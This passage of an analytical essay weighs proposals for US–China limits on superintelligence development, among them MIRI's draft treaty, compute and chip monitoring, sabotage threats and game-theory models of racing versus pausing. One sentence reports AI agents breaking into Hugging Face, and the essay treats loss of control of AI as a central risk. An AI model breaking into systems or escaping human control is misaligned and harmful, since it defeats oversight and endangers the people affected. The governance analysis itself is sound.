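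*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI argues that this is circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing to make a believable threat, and the inspections are supposed to provide that knowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that ordinary spying is enough to begin with. It may be enough for large data centres, but that is much less likely for the research that would matter most.

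Once inspections exist, the threat of sabotage adds a penalty for cheating. In the earlier formula for repeated dealings, a state that values the next period at 0.9 times the current one kept to a limit as long as discovery took no more than six periods. P is what a cheat receives in each period after discovery. If sabotage lowers P from 1 to −1, the state keeps to the limit even when discovery takes ten periods. The threat could therefore make up for somewhat slower inspections, but it could not help if a secret breach had already left the victim unable to respond.

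The threat could also make inspections harder to obtain. Coe and Vaynman found that governments refuse inspectors when the information would help an attacker. A list of every large data centre and what each one does would help a state plan sabotage as much as check compliance. If both governments had openly promised to attack a violator's data centres, each would have good reason to withhold that list.

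Milder penalties would reduce this conflict. A government that discovered a breach could first demand an explanation, then suspend chip sales or match the breach, and use a limited cyberattack only if these failed. Threatening to strike data centres would add little against a nuclear power, which would probably doubt the threat. Washington and Beijing could threaten a third country more convincingly if it had no nuclear weapons and both of them wanted its project stopped.

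## A proposed halt to superintelligence led by two powers

The most detailed plan for an AI treaty also assumes that Washington and Beijing could act together against anyone else's dangerous project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with notes on their precedents. It comes from the governance team at MIRI, which also criticised MAIM. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Countries that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips from members.

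MIRI wants a halt because it fears AI itself rather than war. Its *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that superhuman AI built with present methods would most probably lead to catastrophe. Developers cannot set an AI system's goals directly or say with certainty why it made a choice. Scher and colleagues add that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be enough reason to stop. A government that believed this would have much less reason to cheat, because it would not want to win the race. Abecassis compares the coalition to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat.

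Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough yet. They also accept that their plan would give up the American lead, forgo some useful AI and put sensitive information at risk. In a version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still called the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warned that AI progress could weaken it.

### What companies could still train

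Companies train an AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. The draft limits the total arithmetic used in training, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
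| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the treaty would allow. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Companies could keep running those models but not improve them much.

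The ceiling is an arbitrary number, and rivals can settle on such a number only by explicit negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1974, when they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotonnes. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would prefer to limit what AI can do, but no one can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

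The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these models could do little to help create superintelligence. That judgement looks weaker after July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. If existing models could do much of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what companies use them for, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible.

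### Finding and watching the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it into a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 750 H100s.

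Scher and colleagues chose 16 because so few chips take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. They estimate that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling in 12 days. A country could break the rule with a data centre that its rival might never find. But the same chips would need more than three years for a training run a hundred times larger. As long as superintelligence needs enormous amounts of computing, small hidden sites pose a modest danger.

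New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to the data centre, and the treaty would halt production wherever inspectors could not do so. Tracking will become harder as China builds its own supply chain.

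Inspectors would also have to establish what the chips in a declared data centre were doing. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so slow cables between them could prevent large training runs. Inspectors could measure electricity use, install cameras and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

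Remote checks would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect that chips that can securely report their own activity will take another two to five years to develop. Until then, foreign inspectors would need continuous access to the data centres. Armed forces and intelligence agencies could negotiate lighter checks for sensitive sites, which might make the treaty easier to accept but would create obvious places to cheat.

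### Why research would have to stop too

Limits on computing power lose their effect if developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and would need no permission. A single discovery can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

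The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. Companies could still develop AI for particular uses, such as discovering drugs.

Research is the hardest part to check, because a few people with ordinary computers could make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection and asylum.

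These measures would probably expose a large research programme, since hundreds of people would have to keep it secret. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands, and defectors revealed its scale only after 14 years. The whole halt depends on the research ban, yet inspectors checking for banned research would have much less to look at than in a data centre.

### Answering a breach

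A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. The Executive Council could then order an inspection of the suspected site, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

But the council acts only when all its members agree, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. A refusal would look suspicious, and both governments could still watch each other with satellites and spies. Even so, the veto weakens inspections in the two countries where they are most needed.

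If a violation continued, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind or treat it as a provocation.

The table shows what is meant to prevent cheating in each part of the treaty.

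| Part of the treaty | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| Training in declared data centres | Inspectors on site |
| Registration of existing chips | Sales records, intelligence and inspections |
| Production of new chips | Inspectors in factories |
| Research ban | Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers and national laws |
| Open breach or withdrawal | Fear of sanctions, sabotage or attack |
| Countries outside the treaty | Denial of chips, then fear of the same responses |

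As with MAIM, a threat of military strikes is much less believable between the two nuclear powers than against a small country, even with a promise not to retaliate. The draft also requires a country to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips before it withdraws, but a country determined to race would have little reason to obey.

Scher and colleagues mention firmer alternatives that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could each hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's registered chips, or chips could need regular approval from both countries to keep working. A threat to use the switch might be more believable than a threat of air strikes, because disabling chips would kill nobody. But each government would worry that the other might use the switch in a crisis over Taiwan.

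### When a response comes too late

Suppose, as in the earlier example of sabotage, that other countries need three months to discover a secret project and two more to respond. They stop the project with seven months to spare if it needs 12 months to produce superintelligence, but they are a month too late if better methods cut that to four.

At the historical rate of improvement, this change could take only a year. Computing needs would fall to a third, and the 12-month project would take four months if its length fell in proportion. The other countries would lose their entire safety margin in less than ten months. The research ban is therefore very important for enforcing the other limits.

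If countries could discover the project after one month instead of three, they could stop it by the end of the third month, even if it needed only four months to finish. The draft sets short deadlines to save time, but noticing the project and deciding to use force are likely to take the longest. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give countries much more time, because a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues rejected this because they think governments can monitor chips well enough, and because people would lose the use of existing AI.

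### Four outcomes of a race

Whether Washington and Beijing would want a halt depends partly on how bad they think losing the race would be compared with losing control of AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that a pause can serve a country's own interests. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A country that pauses and still wins faces no such risk.

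A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. Loss of control costs both countries C. Let Δ be the gap in capability and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

**1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>)**

With no gap, this is 50 percent. A larger gap raises it, and more uncertainty brings it back towards 50 percent.

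The model has four possible outcomes. Both countries may race, or both may pause. In the third outcome, each country pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races otherwise. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it has little hope of winning otherwise. The table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to several gaps, with W set to 1 and σ set to 0.1.

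| Gap, with leader's chance of winning | Both race | A pause needs trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 (73%) | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 (88%) | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |
| 0.4 (98%) | Never | Never | C below 4.1 | C above 4.1 |

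C is 2 if both governments think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. Two evenly matched countries can then pause if they trust each other. With a gap of 0.1 they both race, and with a gap of 0.2 or 0.4 only the laggard races. If C is 5, both pause at every gap in the table except zero, where they still need to trust each other to pause.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched countries race only when C is below 0.8, and they pause without needing trust once C reaches 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect. If W is 1 and σ is 0.2, they race when C is below about 0.8 and pause without needing trust when C is above 2.2.

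Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite warnings from researchers, the international AI summits of 2023 and 2024, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. These are weak evidence about C, because C depends on what Trump and Xi believe, and Trump still talks about AI as a race to be won.

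A pause is also less restrictive in this model than in MIRI's draft, because one of the two countries still ends up with safe superintelligence. They are agreeing to race carefully, which may be more attractive than giving up superintelligence for decades. The model also assumes that countries choose only once, so neither can punish a breach. It is more useful for identifying what would make a halt attractive than for predicting one.

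### The suicide region

Tan (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, he argues that even an enormous shared danger would not restrain the two countries once a race was under way, whereas fear of disaster does restrain countries in nuclear deterrence.

Let q now be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, I the cost of the strike, and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. A government that waits keeps what it has. It therefore gains by striking only if the value of success is greater than:

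**(I + (1 − q)D) / q**

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If q, the chance of disarming the enemy, is 5 percent, success must be worth more than 1,920 to justify a strike. If q is 90 percent, success must be worth only more than about 12. Secure nuclear forces protect the peace by keeping q low, and greater destruction makes a strike even less attractive.

In Tan's AI race, q is instead the chance that the first superhuman AI system is safe, I is the cost of launching it, D is the damage if it is unsafe, and V is the value of winning. (Tan calls the technology artificial general intelligence, but assumes it would be powerful enough to dominate a rival.) A country that launches first expects qV − (1 − q)D − I. A country that waits expects −(1 − q)D, because it wins nothing but suffers just as much if its rival's AI is unsafe. The expected damage cancels out, so launching first is better whenever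 V is greater than I/q.

With I at 1, D at 100 and q at 0.5, a country launches if V is above 2, but it loses on average unless V is above 102. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where each country launches despite expecting to lose by it, because waiting looks worse. If D rises to 1,000, the top of the region rises to 1,002 while the bottom stays at 2, so a greater disaster increases the expected loss from launching without making a launch less likely.

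A government that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and the rival's has a 40 percent chance. With D at 100, it would rather launch first even if the AI were worth nothing, because it thinks launching first reduces the danger. American officials who call Chinese models dangerous could easily reason this way.

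### Whether the loser could strike back

Tan says an AI race has no second strike because he assumes the winner takes everything. A country with safe superintelligence would dominate its rival so completely that the rival could not respond. If the AI went wrong, both countries would already be suffering the disaster, so retaliation would add nothing.

He is probably right about an accident that ruined both countries, since a threat of retaliation cannot make it much worse. The claim about victory is weaker, because Fearon gave good reasons to think that submarines and mobile missiles would survive even very capable AI. A loser that could still destroy the winner's cities would probably keep its independence and could resist some demands.

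In Tan's model, however, a modest share for the loser does not stop the race. If S is the loser's share of the prize, a country launches when V is above I/((1 − 2S)q). With the same numbers as before, a quarter share raises the threshold only from 2 to 4, and a 40 percent share raises it to 10. With these numbers, Tan's formula for sharing the prize implies that the loser would need about 49.5 percent before countries waited as long as would be best for both. Nuclear retaliation might save the loser from conquest, but it would not guarantee the loser almost half the benefits of superintelligence.

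The damage cancels out for another reason, which is that Tan expects the rival to launch anyway. Suppose instead that the rival would also hold back with probability r, and that the loser gets no share of the prize. Waiting then sometimes avoids the disaster, and a country launches only if V is greater than:

**(I + r(1 − q)D) / q**

The threshold is still 2 if r is zero, but it rises to 12 if r is 10 percent and to 52 if r is 50 percent. Even a modest chance of mutual restraint therefore makes the size of the disaster matter again. Inspections could raise r by showing each government that the other had stopped.

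Tan accepts that inspections would calm the race early on, when both countries can see that neither is close to success. But he thinks they could cause a rush at the end, because a country that saw its rival about to win might launch an unsafe system first. He recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the benefits, and requiring developers to put down a deposit that they would lose if they launched without a safety certificate.

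A halt that began early enough could avoid that final sprint. In Tan's game, the race has already begun. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the earlier decision to enter the race. In the RAND model, both countries can stay out of the race if the danger of losing control outweighs the advantage of coming first. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far the race has gone.

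### How far ahead the United States is

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Trump put the American lead at 12 to 18 months. He had a political reason to make the lead sound large, while MIRI had a reason to stress how little a pause by one country would achieve.

Test scores also show an American lead. On an index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 in late September 2026. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed 46.3 for its best openly available model. That roughly 12-point gap can't easily be converted into months of lead, and companies on both sides may have better unreleased systems. The scores also don't measure access to chips, which could matter more in a long race.

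Chris McGuire has argued that the race is too close for an agreement because China still hopes to catch up. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports him. In the table, both countries must fear a greater danger before a pause becomes possible when the gap is 0.1 than when it is zero, because the laggard gains more by racing. But a much larger lead does not solve the problem, because although the leader can risk stopping, the laggard keeps racing unless it thinks losing control would be about four times as bad as victory would be good.

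The one advantage of an exact tie is that a pause becomes possible at a lower C, provided that each country trusts the other. Inspections are most useful in this case. With a larger gap, China would probably want more than inspections, such as a share of the benefits or more access to chips. Nobody can say which row of the table describes the United States and China, because the model does not measure the gap in months.

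### Lead, pace or halt

In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic puts keeping the American lead first. The case for this is that a country well ahead can spend time on safety without immediately losing, and has more to offer or withhold in a negotiation. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader that is far enough ahead pauses whatever its rival does. But the country behind may respond by racing harder, and Beijing might believe that Washington would use the extra time to secure permanent dominance.

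Others want the leading developers to coordinate the pace of their work. An open letter argued for this in July 2026, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace across the industry, and finally cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

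Pacing requires less of governments than a halt, because companies could keep improving their products. It also gives governments time to respond to warning signs. But it is not obvious what would count as slow enough, and both countries would still be pursuing the same goal. If Tan is right about the final sprint, an agreed pace would be most likely to break down when it mattered most. Findings from evaluators at two American companies would also be of little use to Beijing unless it could trust them.

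MIRI favours a halt because it doubts that anyone will know how to control superintelligence in time. Scher and colleagues object to waiting because chips will spread, secret data centres may appear, and methods that need less computing will make monitoring harder. A dangerous model would also be harder to control once someone had trained it. These are strong reasons to prepare early, but weaker reasons to expect Washington and Beijing to accept a halt that could last decades, especially when the two governments do not yet share MIRI's estimate of the danger.

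Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the full treaty in stages. The two governments could begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. They could then exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only later.

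The early steps would help a government that wanted to pace AI as well as one that wanted to halt it, since both would need to know where the chips are. They would appeal less to a government set on keeping its lead, because lists of chip locations would help its rival judge how far behind it was.
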